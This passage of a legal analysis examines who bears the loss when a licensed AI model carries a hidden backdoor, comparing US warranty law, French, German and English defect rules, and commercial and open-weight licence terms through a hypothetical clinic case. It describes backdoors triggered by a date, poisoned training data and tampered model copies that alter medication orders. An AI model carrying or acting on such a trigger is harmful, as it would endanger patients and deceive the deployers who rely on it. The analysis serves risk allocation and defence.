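Under section 2-607, a deployer with a valid warranty must tell the developer about a breach within a reasonable time after it discovers or should have discovered the breach, or it loses every remedy. The rule therefore does not penalise a deployer for a backdoor that nobody could have noticed. But if the deployer dismisses the first strange orders as ordinary model errors for a year, the developer may argue that a reasonable company would have recognised the pattern and complained.

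The normal measure of damages under section 2-714 is the difference between the value of the goods as delivered and the value they would have had if they matched the warranty. For a model that is unsafe to use, that could be much of the licence fee. The larger sums in a backdoor case are consequential damages, which cover further losses such as refunds to customers and compensation to people the product injured. The buyer can recover these losses only if it could not reasonably have prevented them. A developer would argue that the deployer could have prevented them by checking the model's medication orders against the patient's record.

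Section 2-719 lets the parties limit these remedies, for example to repair or a refund. If an exclusive remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the Code's other remedies. A promise to repair a backdoored model may fail because a developer could retrain the model several times and still be unable to show that the backdoor was gone. A refund remedy is harder to challenge on this ground, since the developer can provide a refund more easily than a repair.

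Many contracts also exclude consequential damages in a separate clause. Courts disagree on whether that clause remains enforceable when a repair remedy fails. If judged separately from the remedy, it is valid unless it is unconscionable, which roughly means grossly unfair. The Code presumes that excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but does not presume this for commercial losses. The deployer's €1.5 million shutdown loss is commercial, so such an exclusion would probably defeat that part of its claim.

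The time limit for a warranty claim can run out before a latent defect appears. Under the D.C. Code's *Statute of limitations in contracts for sale* (2019), which follows section 2-725, a buyer must sue within four years. The period normally starts when the seller delivers the goods, whether or not the buyer knows of the breach. The contract can shorten it to one year but cannot extend it. One of the backdoors in the sleeper agents study responded to the year given in the prompt. If a developer delivered weights in January 2027 with a backdoor that responded only to the year 2032, the warranty claim would expire before the backdoor did any harm in ordinary use.

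An exception applies when a warranty explicitly extends to future performance and the buyer can discover the breach only later. The limitations period then starts when the buyer discovers, or should have discovered, the breach. An implied warranty is unlikely to qualify because its terms are not explicit, so a deployer that wants this protection has to negotiate an express warranty of future performance.

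The starting date is less clear for a hosted model. The developer may replace the model several times during one contract, and a deployer could argue that each new version is a new delivery. The deployer could also compare an annual licence to a lease. Under Article 2A of the Code, which covers leases of goods, the lessor usually gives a similar warranty of merchantability. Leitess, in *Statute of limitations*, explains that in the District of Columbia the limitation period for a lease claim can start when the injured party discovers the breach or should have discovered it. If a backdoor is dormant, this rule is much better for the deployer than four years from delivery. But the deployer would have to persuade a court to treat the licence as a lease, as well as to treat the model as goods.

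### Defects the developer knew about

A disclaimer may not protect a developer that knew about the backdoor when it signed. In general, a buyer who sues for fraudulent concealment must show that the seller knew an important fact, had a duty to disclose it, and hid it with intent to deceive. The buyer must also show that they relied on the false impression and suffered a loss. Many states require especially convincing evidence of fraud. A successful buyer can usually choose between undoing the contract and claiming damages.

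The duty to disclose is the most debatable part, because businesses need not tell each other everything. Hillman and O'Rourke (2009), in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, quote the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. Under the Restatement, a party's silence about a fact counts as a statement that the fact does not exist if the party knows that disclosure would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and if staying silent would violate good faith and fair dealing. A seller is ordinarily expected to disclose a known latent defect that would probably stop the buyer from buying at the agreed price. Under the comments to section 2-314 of the UCC, even someone who makes a single isolated sale, and so gives no warranty of merchantability, must also disclose known defects that are material and hidden.

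Hillman and O'Rourke had written a version of this duty for software as reporters, or lead drafters, of the Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private law-reform organisation, published the Principles after its members unanimously approved the final draft on 19 May 2009. Under section 3.05(b), a software supplier promises that the software has no "material hidden defects" that the supplier knows about. The Principles cover licences and hosted access as well as sales, so a deployer relying on them would not have to prove that a model is goods. A developer might still argue that weights are data rather than software, but this would be difficult if it supplied them with the program that runs them.

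The section applies only if the supplier receives money or a right to payment, so it covers the developer in the clinic case but not someone who gives weights away. The supplier must also have actually known of the defect at the time of the transfer. Carelessness is not enough, nor are reports that the supplier had not reasonably had time to investigate. If a licence renews every year, a deployer could argue that each renewal is a new transfer. The developer would then have to disclose a backdoor discovered in the first year before renewing for a second.

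A defect is material if the customer does not get substantially what it bargained for. The reporters' main example is software that the supplier knows will need major workarounds, cause long periods of downtime or never do what it promised. A backdoored model may work perfectly for months, but a deployer can argue that it bargained for a model it could safely sell, and that it would have had to withdraw the assistant as soon as it learned of the backdoor. That argument is persuasive for a backdoor that changes medication orders, but much weaker for a harmless trigger that the developer uses to recognise copies of its model.

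Finally, the defect must be hidden, meaning that no testing the customer did or should have done would have revealed it. This could give a defence even to a developer that planted a backdoor deliberately. If the deployer held the weights and a court decided that it should have scanned them, a backdoor that the scan would have found might not count as hidden. Concealment law has a similar limit, because the duty to disclose usually depends on whether the other side could reasonably have discovered the fact.

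The supplier cannot disclaim this warranty. As Hillman and O'Rourke note, it can avoid liability only by disclosing the defect. The disclosure must be clear enough for a reasonable user to understand.

### The dispute over section 3.05(b)

Software companies objected strongly. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, an open-source group not usually allied with Microsoft, wrote a joint letter warning of more litigation. A committee of corporate lawyers complained about the cost of notifying users of defects. Mark Radcliffe, a software licensing lawyer at DLA Piper, argued in a CBS News interview, *Mandatory Software Warranties for Everyone*, that the meanings of "material" and "hidden" were unclear and that a warranty nobody could disclaim went against decades of practice. He also expected the rule to override limits on liability and to make suppliers answerable to customers who had bought from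 a reseller.

The reporters replied that the terms were familiar, since courts already decide whether a breach of contract is material and the UCC already has a rule on what a buyer's examination should have revealed. Hillman suggests that a supplier could often give notice cheaply by posting a list of defects on its website or sending an email. Hillman and O'Rourke argue that a customer who reads an "as is" disclaimer understands that the supplier makes no promises about unknown defects, but not that the supplier already knows the product is largely worthless.

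The reporters' broadest claim was that section 3.05(b) created no new law. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes the section as codifying the existing duties of disclosure and good faith and the law of fraudulent concealment. This is largely right about the underlying duty, but neither of the two court decisions quoted in the reporters' 2009 statement involved software. One, *Hill v. Jones*, was about termites in a house. The section would also make a customer's case easier. A critic pointed out that fraud requires intent to deceive. The reporters answered that a court would normally infer intent when a supplier sells software it knows to be defective to a customer who cannot discover the defect. That inference is sensible, but section 3.05(b) makes it unnecessary. A deployer that could prove knowledge but not intent would have a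 claim under the Principles, but might lose a fraud claim.

The Principles are not law unless a court adopts them. It is unclear whether any court has decided a case on section 3.05(b), and the American Law Institute's page on the work, *Principles of the Law, Software Contracts*, mentions no decision that has applied it. Radcliffe considered the Institute's statements of the law almost as influential as court decisions, but a careful lawyer would use section 3.05(b) to support a claim for concealment rather than rely on it alone.

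### How the origin of the backdoor changes the claim

The deployer's strongest case is against a developer that planted the backdoor itself. That developer knew about the backdoor at the time of the contract, and Hillman and O'Rourke point to many decisions in which courts did not let a party contract out of liability for concealment. The main difficulty is evidence, because the deployer would need training records, internal messages or employee testimony, most of which it could obtain only after suing, when it could demand documents from the developer.

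If a rogue employee planted the backdoor, the case may depend on whether the employee's knowledge counts as the company's. US agency law generally attributes to a company what its employees know about matters within their duties, except when an employee acts against the company's interests, as a saboteur does. That exception generally does not apply against an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith, and a deployer that paid for a licence could argue that it was one. The developer would answer that section 3.05(b) requires actual awareness and that it was also a victim.

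When an outsider poisons the training data, the developer usually does not know. In that case the developer has concealed nothing, and the deployer must rely on the implied warranties, which the licence has probably excluded. Concealment becomes an issue if the developer discovers the poisoned documents and keeps licensing the model without telling new customers.

When someone alters a copy of the model, the original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after it delivered the model. The deployer's claim is against whoever supplied the altered copy. If that was an anonymous volunteer on Hugging Face, there was probably no sale, no merchant and no payment, so neither the implied warranties nor section 3.05(b) would help. A fraud claim does not require payment, but the deployer would first have to find the volunteer.

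Contract claims are weakest when the behaviour is unintended, since the developer may not know about it and a court may regard it as an ordinary imperfection. But developers test their models extensively, and the results may show what they knew. After CrowdStrike published its findings on DeepSeek-R1, it became harder for the developer to deny knowing about the problem, but also harder for a new customer to call it hidden.

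### The clinic case

The deployer's own loss is €1.5 million. If it also has to compensate the patient and the clinic, it can try to recover those payments from the developer as consequential damages, which brings the possible claim to €3 million. It might also recover part of the €400,000 licence fee. The table assumes that a court applies Article 2 and finds the model unmerchantable.

| Situation | What the deployer could recover from the developer |
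|---|---|
| No valid disclaimer or limit on remedies | Up to €3 million, plus part of the fee, less any loss it could reasonably have prevented |
| Valid disclaimer, developer did not know of the backdoor | Nothing under the implied warranties |
| Warranty stands, but the contract excludes consequential damages | At most part of the fee |
| Developer knew of the backdoor and concealed it | Up to €3 million, though the developer may argue that a liability cap still applies |
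| Deployer sues more than four years after delivery | Normally nothing for breach of warranty |

Concealment may also extend the time to sue. Section 2-725 leaves each state's rules on suspending time limits in place, and many states suspend them while a defendant fraudulently conceals the facts.

The clinic has its own contract with the deployer and can make the same kind of warranty claim for its €900,000. The deployer would be liable even though it did not know about the backdoor, unless its customer contract also excluded the implied warranties. A deployer that accepted the developer's disclaimer but forgot to include its own would have to pay the clinic and could not pass the loss on to the developer.

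The patient has no contract with either company. Section 2-318 of the Code extends a seller's warranties to some people outside the contract, but states could choose among several versions. The narrowest covers only the buyer's family, household and guests, which would leave out a clinic's patient. Broader versions cover anyone who could reasonably be expected to be affected by the goods. In a state with the narrow version, the patient would probably have to sue in tort for the €600,000.

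## Hidden defects in French, German and English contract law

In the United States, a valid disclaimer usually leaves the deployer to bear the loss from a backdoor that neither side knew about. The same disclaimer could have no effect in France. In Germany it would probably work if the developer drafted it carefully, and in England it would usually have to be reasonable to be enforceable. The outcome depends heavily on how a court classifies the licence, because all three countries developed their rules on defects for sales and leases of physical things.

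### The French guarantee

Articles 1641 to 1649 of the French Civil Code make a seller liable for hidden defects in the thing sold. The defect must have existed before the sale and must either make the thing unfit for its intended use or reduce its usefulness so much that the buyer would have paid less or not bought it at all. Article 1642 excludes defects that the buyer could have discovered for itself.

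A backdoor that changes medication orders is clearly serious enough, and a deployer with only hosted access could hardly have discovered it. If the deployer held the weights, the developer could argue, as in the United States, that a scan would have revealed it.

The buyer can return the thing for a refund, or keep it and recover part of the price. Under article 1646, a seller that did not know of the defect owes only the price and the costs of the sale. Under article 1645, a seller that knew must compensate the buyer for all its losses. In the clinic case, the deployer could recover its €400,000 fee from a seller that did not know of the defect, and could claim up to €3 million more from one that did.

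French courts treat every professional seller as if it knew about the defect, even though the text of article 1646 protects a developer that knew nothing about the backdoor. *Chambre commerciale — 5 juillet 2023* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, concerned a company that had bought a used tractor with a defective engine. According to *Contrat & patrimoine*, a newsletter from the French bar council (Conseil national des barreaux), the dealer considered the defect completely undetectable. It argued that a rule preventing it from proving its ignorance violated its right to a fair trial, at least when the buyer was also a professional. The court disagreed and held that no evidence can rebut the presumption that a professional seller knew of the defect. The dealer had to refund the price and pay for the hire of a replacement tractor.

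The court reasoned that professional sellers have the skill to judge what they sell, and that the presumption makes them check it carefully before selling it. This reasoning suits a tractor dealer better than a developer, because no known test can rule out a backdoor. But the presumption applies even if no check would have found the defect. It would also apply to the deployer when it sells to clinics, even if it had never held the weights.

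The presumption also affects disclaimers, because Article 1643 lets a seller exclude the guarantee only for defects it did not know about. The law presumes that professional sellers know of defects, so they cannot rely on a clause that limits or excludes the guarantee, as the Cour de cassation (2023) confirmed.

French courts make an exception when the buyer and seller are professionals in the same specialty, on the theory that such a buyer can judge the risk. A developer could argue that a company building AI products shares its specialty. The deployer would reply that designing medical software is a different trade from training foundation models. It could also point out that courts have refused to apply the exception to defects that even a specialist buyer could not have detected. A very well-hidden backdoor therefore weakens the developer's position in France, but does not affect a valid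 disclaimer in the United States.

### French time limits and claims along the chain

The French time limits also suit dormant defects. The Cour de cassation's *Chambre mixte — 21 juillet 2023* (2023) concerned a car that Hyundai's French company sold to a dealer in March 2007 and the dealer resold in October 2010. The new owners took the dealer to court in December 2014, and the dealer brought in Hyundai six months later. Hyundai argued that its liability had expired because the time limit ran from the 2007 sale.

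The court rejected this. A buyer has two years from discovering the defect. A seller seeking recourse has two years from the date its own customer sues it. Neither can sue a company more than 20 years after that company made the sale. A French buyer could therefore still sue over the backdoor that stays dormant until 2032, by which time the US warranty claim would have expired.

*Le régime de la prescription de l'article 1648 du Code civil* (2023) reports that the July 2023 rulings also classified the two years as a limitation period. This helps buyers because French law suspends such periods while a court-appointed expert investigates, and an investigation into a model's weights and training data could easily take a year or more.

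A later buyer can also sue the original seller directly. In another case, a company exercised an option to buy although it had known of the defect for more than two months. The Cour de cassation (2024) held that this knowledge did not affect the claim against the original seller. A clinic that bought a copy of the assistant might therefore be able to claim from the developer instead of the deployer, provided that each transaction in the chain was a sale.

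### Whether a French licence is a sale

These rules were long thought not to apply to software. An older written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, concerned a magazine that had given its readers a floppy disk containing a virus. The answer stated that the guarantee requires a sale, whereas the disk was a gift, and that courts generally did not apply the guarantee to software because software is intangible. The sale requirement still matters for free, open-weight models.

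A 2024 ruling by the Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 22-23.657*, weakens the point about intangible property. A supplier had delivered about €450,000 worth of software to a reseller that became insolvent before paying. The supplier relied on a clause that let it keep ownership until it was paid. A finance company with a competing claim objected that a software licence is a lease, not a sale. Following rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, the French court held that supplying a downloaded copy with a permanent licence, for a price, transfers ownership of the copy and is a sale.

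The case did not involve a hidden defect, so it does not prove that the guarantee covers software. Still, it would be odd to treat the same transaction as a sale when the supplier claims payment but not when the customer complains about quality. A deployer that paid once for permanent use of the weights therefore has a good argument that the guarantee applies.

The deployer in the clinic case pays €400,000 a year, which looks more like rent, so a French court might apply the rules on leases. Under article 1721 of the Civil Code, a lessor is liable even for defects it did not know about if they prevent use of the thing, and must compensate the lessee for resulting losses. However, the parties to a lease have more freedom to exclude this guarantee than a professional seller has to exclude its own, although article 1170 strikes out clauses that deprive a party's essential obligation of its substance.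 If the court instead regards hosted access as a service, the deployer may have to prove that the developer did not do what it promised. A developer can therefore avoid the strictest French rules by licensing its model for a limited time.

### Hosted software as a lease in Germany

German law can be more generous to a subscriber than to a buyer. In 2006 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, classified a contract for using software over the internet on the provider's servers as mainly a lease, because the customer was paying for temporary use. The court held that the customer did not need physical possession, and that the software counted as a thing because it was stored on a physical medium.

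Lawyers no longer depend on that last argument. Section 548a of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, applies the rules for leasing things to the lease of digital products. An Act of 25 June 2021 introduced the section, and Wagner and Ruttloff's *Synopse zu den Änderungen des BGB und anderer Gesetze* sets out the Act alongside the older text. A developer could still argue that hosted access to a foundation model is a service because the deployer pays for answers. The deployer would reply that it pays to use a program and writes the requests itself.

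A lessor must supply the thing in a condition suitable for the agreed use and keep it that way. If a defect makes it unusable, the customer owes no rent for that period under section 536. Under section 536a, the lessor is also liable for damages, even without fault, if the defect already existed when the parties made the contract. For a later defect, the lessor is liable for damages only if it was responsible for the cause or was late in repairing the defect.

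The no-fault rule is much older than hosted software. The Bundesgerichtshof applied it in an apartment case under an earlier version of the provision, holding that the lessor's fault did not matter because the defects existed when the parties signed. The same reasoning applies to a backdoor that was already in the model at signature, whatever its origin.

Hosted models make it harder to establish when a defect arose, because developers replace them. If the parties sign in January and the developer switches to a backdoored version in June, the defect arose during the contract. The deployer would then need to show that the developer was responsible for it, for example through careless filtering of training data. A deployer should therefore record which version it was using at signature and when the developer changed it.

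Under section 536b, the customer normally loses its rights if it knew of the defect when it signed, or failed to notice it through gross negligence. Failing to run an imperfect scanner is unlikely to count as gross negligence, at least until such scans become routine. Section 536c requires the customer to report a defect promptly once it becomes apparent. A deployer that did not report a pattern of wrong medication orders could lose its claim to damages to the extent that this prevented the developer from fixing the problem.

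### Exclusions and concealment in Germany

Most deployers don't benefit from the no-fault rule because suppliers exclude it in their standard terms. German courts usually review such terms closely, even between businesses, but they generally accept this exclusion because German law normally awards damages only for fault, so the exclusion restores the ordinary rule. The supplier must state the exclusion clearly and put it where a customer would expect it.

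Despite the exclusion, a developer can still be liable for its own carelessness. Standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence or for personal injury caused by negligence, and courts largely apply these limits to business contracts too. If a developer breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it can usually limit its liability to typical, foreseeable losses. A deployer facing a well-drafted contract would therefore have to argue about how carefully the developer trained and tested the model, much as in a negligence case.

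Under section 536d of the German Civil Code, a lessor cannot rely on an exclusion of liability for a defect it fraudulently concealed, because an exclusion is meant to divide a risk that neither party can measure. A lessor that already knows about the defect is passing on a loss, and the lessee has agreed to something different from what it thought.

German courts generally require only that a party thought a defect possible, accepted that the other side did not know, and realised that disclosure might have changed the other side's decision. A developer that licensed a model its own scan had flagged, without investigating or telling customers, could meet this test. Under the American Law Institute's Principles, by contrast, the deployer would have to prove that the developer actually knew of the defect.

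A deployer that buys a permanent copy of the weights has a weaker claim in Germany than one that rents access. Sales law generally requires fault for damages, and claims normally expire two years after delivery. A tenant's claim for damages expires three years after the end of the year in which the claim arose and the tenant learned of it, or would have learned of it if not grossly negligent. Even without that knowledge, claims for financial losses normally expire ten years after they arose.

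Someone who downloads free weights has the weakest claim. If a court treats the release as a gift, the German Civil Code makes the donor liable only for intent and gross negligence, and for a hidden defect only if the donor fraudulently concealed it. A volunteer who uploads an altered model without knowing about its backdoor would usually owe nothing under these rules.

### Satisfactory quality in England

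English law also implies promises about quality when a business sells goods. Section 14 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* requires goods to meet the standard that a reasonable person would regard as satisfactory, given their description, price and other relevant circumstances. Quality includes safety and fitness for common purposes. If the buyer makes a particular purpose known and reasonably relies on the seller's skill, the goods must also be reasonably fit for that purpose.

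A seller cannot defend itself by proving that the defect was impossible to find. In *Frost v Aylesbury Dairy* (1905), a woman died of typhoid after drinking infected milk, and the dairy was liable even though no amount of skill would have revealed the infection (NWTF, 2012). A backdoored model resembles that milk because it seems normal in every ordinary test.

If the buyer examined the goods before the contract, it loses protection only for defects that the examination ought to have revealed. A deployer that asked the model routine medical questions would not lose its claim just because a scan of the weights might have found more. This rule is better for buyers than the French one, under which a seller is not liable for defects that the buyer could have discovered.

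A model may not count as goods under English law. In *Computer Associates UK Ltd v The Software Incubator Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2018), a sales agent claimed compensation under rules that protected only agents selling goods. Lady Justice Gloster concluded that downloaded software was not goods because it was intangible. She admitted that this "seems artificial in the modern age". The same program would count as goods if supplied on a disk, and courts have treated gas and electricity as goods. But she thought that earlier decisions left any change to the legislature.

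The dispute later reached the EU's Court of Justice, which held that software supplied electronically under a perpetual licence can be goods under the EU's Commercial Agents Directive, according to Slaughter and May's *Can downloadable software be "goods"?*. The ruling does not interpret the 1979 Act, so a deployer that downloaded weights still cannot be confident that section 14 protects it.

Judges can imply a promise into a contract without relying on the Act. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), one judge suggested that the common law would imply a promise that the program was reasonably fit for its purpose, though the decision did not depend on this suggestion. Lady Justice Gloster later cited the case for the view that a program alone is not goods. If a court treats hosted access as a service, the deployer would have to prove carelessness, as in the United States.

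### The English test for exclusion clauses

If the developer made an implied promise, it will probably have tried to exclude that promise. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows many exclusions between businesses only if they were reasonable when the parties signed, and the party relying on an exclusion must prove that it was reasonable. No contract term or notice can exclude a business's liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

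Courts have reached different results under the reasonableness test in two software cases. In *St Albans*, a software error made a council overestimate the number of local taxpayers, which cost it about £1.3 million. The courts found a £100,000 liability cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had far greater resources and £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld limits agreed between two experienced businesses of similar bargaining power. A small deployer that had to accept a large developer's standard terms is closer to the council's position. A deployer that negotiated a lower fee in return for taking more risk would find it hard to challenge the limits.

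The wording of a disclaimer also matters. EM Law (2026), a law firm that drafts AI contracts, warns that a general disclaimer may not be specific enough to cover a serious, avoidable fault. A clause stating that "AI outputs may be inaccurate" describes ordinary errors, so a deployer could argue that it does not cover a planted backdoor. However, a customer that acknowledges in the contract that some outputs will be wrong may be unable to base a claim on inaccurate outputs later, a rule EM Law calls contractual estoppel. A developer would be safer with a clause that mentions hidden behaviour and data poisoning, although it might prompt the deployer to ask what the developer had done about them.

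The Act's main controls on exclusion clauses do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. If a French deployer and a US developer choose English law as a neutral option, the deployer could therefore lose the French presumption without gaining the English reasonableness test.

English law also protects a deployer less than French or German law when the developer stays silent about a defect. A business cannot exclude liability for its own fraud, but it has no general duty to tell the other side about defects. A false answer, a misleading half-truth or active concealment can amount to fraud, but silence usually does not. A deployer would therefore do well to ask in writing whether the developer knows of any backdoor. Even if the developer stayed silent, its knowledge may help the deployer show that an exclusion of liability was unreasonable.

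A contract claim normally expires six years after the breach, even if the deployer has not noticed it. For a sale, this usually means six years after delivery. If the developer deliberately concealed the relevant facts, the period starts when the deployer discovers the concealment or could reasonably have discovered it.

### Consumers who buy digital products

Consumers have better protection under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, which covers contracts in which a business supplies digital content or services to a consumer for money or, in most cases, personal data. EU countries have applied it since January 2022. The product must match the contract and have the quality and security that consumers can reasonably expect, and the supplier is liable for defects even if it is not at fault.

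This responsibility lasts for the whole supply period of a subscription and for at least two years after a single download. During the first year after a download, the supplier generally has to prove that the product was not defective when supplied. The consumer can ask for a repair and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract. A general disclaimer cannot remove these rights. The Directive leaves damages, including those for injury or lost earnings, to national law. A supplier that has to compensate a consumer may have recourse under national law against a company earlier in the chain.

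The Directive excludes most free and open-source software if the consumer pays nothing and gives up no personal data for commercial use. Similarly, under section 516a of the German Code, the consumer rules replace the lenient rules on defective gifts when a business gives a consumer a digital product in return for personal data.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and a business cannot contract out of these duties. This avoids the argument over whether software counts as goods. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) pointed out that business customers received no equivalent reform. Neither the Act nor the Directive would help the clinic, because it bought the assistant as a business, but they could help a patient who had bought a medication app directly.

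### Comparison

The table compares the licences for which each country's rules on defects are most developed.

| | France: permanent copy sold for a price | Germany: hosted model treated as a lease | England: licence between businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have known? | No, because the law presumes that a professional seller knew | No, if the backdoor existed when the parties signed | No, if the model counts as goods; for a service, the deployer must prove carelessness |
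| Can the developer exclude liability? | Usually not, except between specialists in the same field | It can exclude no-fault liability, unless it fraudulently concealed the defect | Usually only if the exclusion is reasonable, and never for its own fraud |
| How long does the deployer have? | Two years from discovery or from its customer's lawsuit, up to 20 years after the sale | Three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and it learned of the claim, with a longer maximum period | Six years from the breach, or longer after deliberate concealment |

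### The clinic case

As in the United States, the deployer could claim up to €3 million if it also has to compensate the patient and the clinic. The estimates below assume that the backdoor was in the model from the start, that the deployer sued in time and that the court accepted all three losses as consequences of the defect.

| Contract | Nobody knew, no exclusion | Nobody knew, standard exclusion | Developer fraudulently concealed the backdoor |
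|---|---|---|---|
| French sale of a permanent copy | Up to €3 million | Up to €3 million, unless the same-specialty exception applies | Up to €3 million |
| French annual licence treated as a lease | Up to €3 million | Probably nothing, if the exclusion is valid | Up to €3 million |
| German hosted model | Up to €3 million | Nothing unless the developer was at fault | Up to €3 million |
| English sale of goods | Up to €3 million | Nothing if the exclusion is reasonable | Up to €3 million |
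| English hosted service | Nothing unless the developer was careless or broke an express promise | Nothing if the exclusion is reasonable | Up to €3 million |

Because this deployer pays an annual fee, the second, third and fifth rows are the most realistic for it. In each, a well-drafted exclusion would probably leave the deployer to bear its own €1.5 million loss if the developer had been careful.

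The deployer's position could be worse in France if it rented the model but sold permanent copies of the assistant. As a professional seller, it could not rely on a disclaimer and would probably owe the clinic the full €900,000 if the defect corrupted the records. Its contract with the developer, however, might validly exclude any claim to recover that money. It could avoid this gap by renting the assistant to clinics on similar terms, or by insisting that the developer cover claims from customers.

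The patient has no contract with either company, so the main claims for the €600,000 are in negligence and product liability, including claims under the revised EU Product Liability Directive in France and Germany.

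## What model licences promise, exclude and indemnify

Unless the law overrides it, the licence determines how much of a loss the deployer can recover. The large developers publish standard terms that most customers accept unchanged, and these terms leave nearly all of the loss from a backdoor with the deployer. Some customers can negotiate, but they need precise wording, because a common clause against malicious code may not cover behaviour that a model learned in training.

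### Standard terms for hosted models

The only warranty of quality in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. OpenAI otherwise supplies them "as is". A deployer could argue that a model that changes medication orders does not work as documented. That argument is hard to make because documentation mostly describes what a model can do and rarely rules out other behaviour.

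In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it is authorised to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It makes no promise about quality and disclaims the implied warranties by name. The customer is responsible for judging whether an output is suitable and whether a person should review it.

Both companies cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and exclude indirect and consequential losses. OpenAI lifts both limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It replaced its agreement in January 2026, and the new version has the same exceptions to the cap, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic's terms, which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, make an exception only for indemnities. Anthropic's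 limits also apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Google Cloud also limits the amount of its liability, in a section it last changed in October 2025.

The licence may not permit a medication-ordering assistant. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* go further and forbid use in clinical practice. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October 2026. A deployer that ignored such a ban would breach its contract before any backdoor did harm, so the deployer in the clinic case would first need a licence that allows clinical use.

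### Open-weight licences

A deployer that downloads free weights usually gets no promise about quality and no compensation. The Apache License 2.0, which many model developers use, makes the user responsible for deciding whether the work is suitable. It excludes liability for all damages unless the law requires it or the parties agree to it in writing. The MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, excludes all liability.

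Meta's own licence for Llama 4, dated 5 April 2025, excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. It also requires the user to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to the user's use or distribution of the model. A company that pays nothing for Llama may therefore take on a liability that a company using DeepSeek-R1 does not.

The table compares these terms. All of them supply the model "as is", apart from OpenAI's promise about documentation.

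| Terms | Promise about quality | Limit on the developer's liability | What the developer indemnifies | What the customer indemnifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement (May 2025) | Services match their documentation | Twelve months' fees, and no indirect losses | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to its applications, its content or its breach of the agreement |
| Anthropic, commercial terms (June 2025) | None | Twelve months' fees, and no indirect losses | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses |
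| Apache License 2.0 (2004) | None | No damages, unless the law or a written agreement requires them | Nothing | Claims against contributors that result from any extra warranty it offers |
| MIT licence, used for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | None | No liability | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence (April 2025) | None | No lost profits or indirect losses | Nothing | Any third-party claim related to its use or distribution of the model |

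### How an indemnity works

Suppose a publisher sues the deployer, alleging that the assistant's answers copy its drug handbook. Anthropic's indemnity covers this kind of claim, because it applies to claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or the outputs, violate someone's intellectual property rights. It also covers claims about the data Anthropic used for training.

The deployer must notify Anthropic of a claim promptly, but late notice ends Anthropic's obligation only if the delay materially harms the defence. Anthropic then controls the case, including the choice of lawyers, the strategy and any settlement negotiations, and the deployer must cooperate. The deployer can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, but it cannot insist on a trial merely because it expects to win.

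Anthropic can still refuse to pay to the extent that an exclusion applies. Its exclusions include claims that arise from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the service or the outputs, and from combining either with other companies' technology. OpenAI similarly excludes claims that would not have arisen without the customer's application. That exclusion could cover the publisher's claim if, for example, the deployer had uploaded the handbook itself.

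If no exclusion applies, the developer pays the judgment or settlement, and neither company's terms apply the twelve-month cap to this payment. A deployer that pays €400,000 a year could therefore have a €3 million copyright judgment covered in full, but could recover at most €400,000 of a €3 million loss from a backdoor.

### Whether an indemnity covers a backdoor

None of these indemnities covers the losses in the clinic case, because neither the injured patient nor the clinic with corrupted records alleges that anyone infringed their intellectual property. The indemnities would help only with an unusual backdoor, such as one that made the model reproduce a copyrighted book when the trigger appeared.

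Other developers have focused on the same risk. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe among the companies that had announced intellectual property protection for outputs by the end of 2023. Google's protection depends on how the customer gets the model. Google Cloud lists Gemini models used through its cloud service among the products its additional indemnity covers, but not Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

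The usual exclusions could still defeat a claim over a backdoor even if "personal injury and property damage" were added to the covered claims. The assistant combines the developer's model with the deployer's software, and if the deployer fine-tuned the model, it also modified it. The trigger arrives in an input, so a developer could also argue that the clinic's own order caused the claim. A deployer that negotiates a wider indemnity therefore needs to narrow the exclusions as well. It also needs separate wording for its own shutdown costs, since these indemnities cover only claims by third parties.

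The customer's indemnity is more likely to apply to a backdoor than the developer's. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover third-party claims related to its applications, including legal fees. If the patient sued the developer under such a term, the developer could ask the deployer to pay, even though the defect was in the model. The deployer would have a reasonable defence in many US states, because courts there require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, and OpenAI's clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence.

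Anthropic's version is narrower, but it covers claims "related to" the inputs of the customer and its users. A developer with this term could point out that the clinic's order contained the trigger. The deployer would reply that the order was normal and that the patient's complaint is about the model. Anthropic also gives up its indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. This exception would protect the deployer if the developer planted the backdoor, but it might not if an outsider poisoned the training data without the developer noticing.

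The liability caps in both agreements also do not apply to the customer's indemnity, so a deployer could owe the developer more than it could recover from it. However, the party that pays under an indemnity controls the defence, and the other party must cooperate. A deployer defending the developer might therefore see training records that it would otherwise struggle to obtain.

### What a cap of one year's fees is worth

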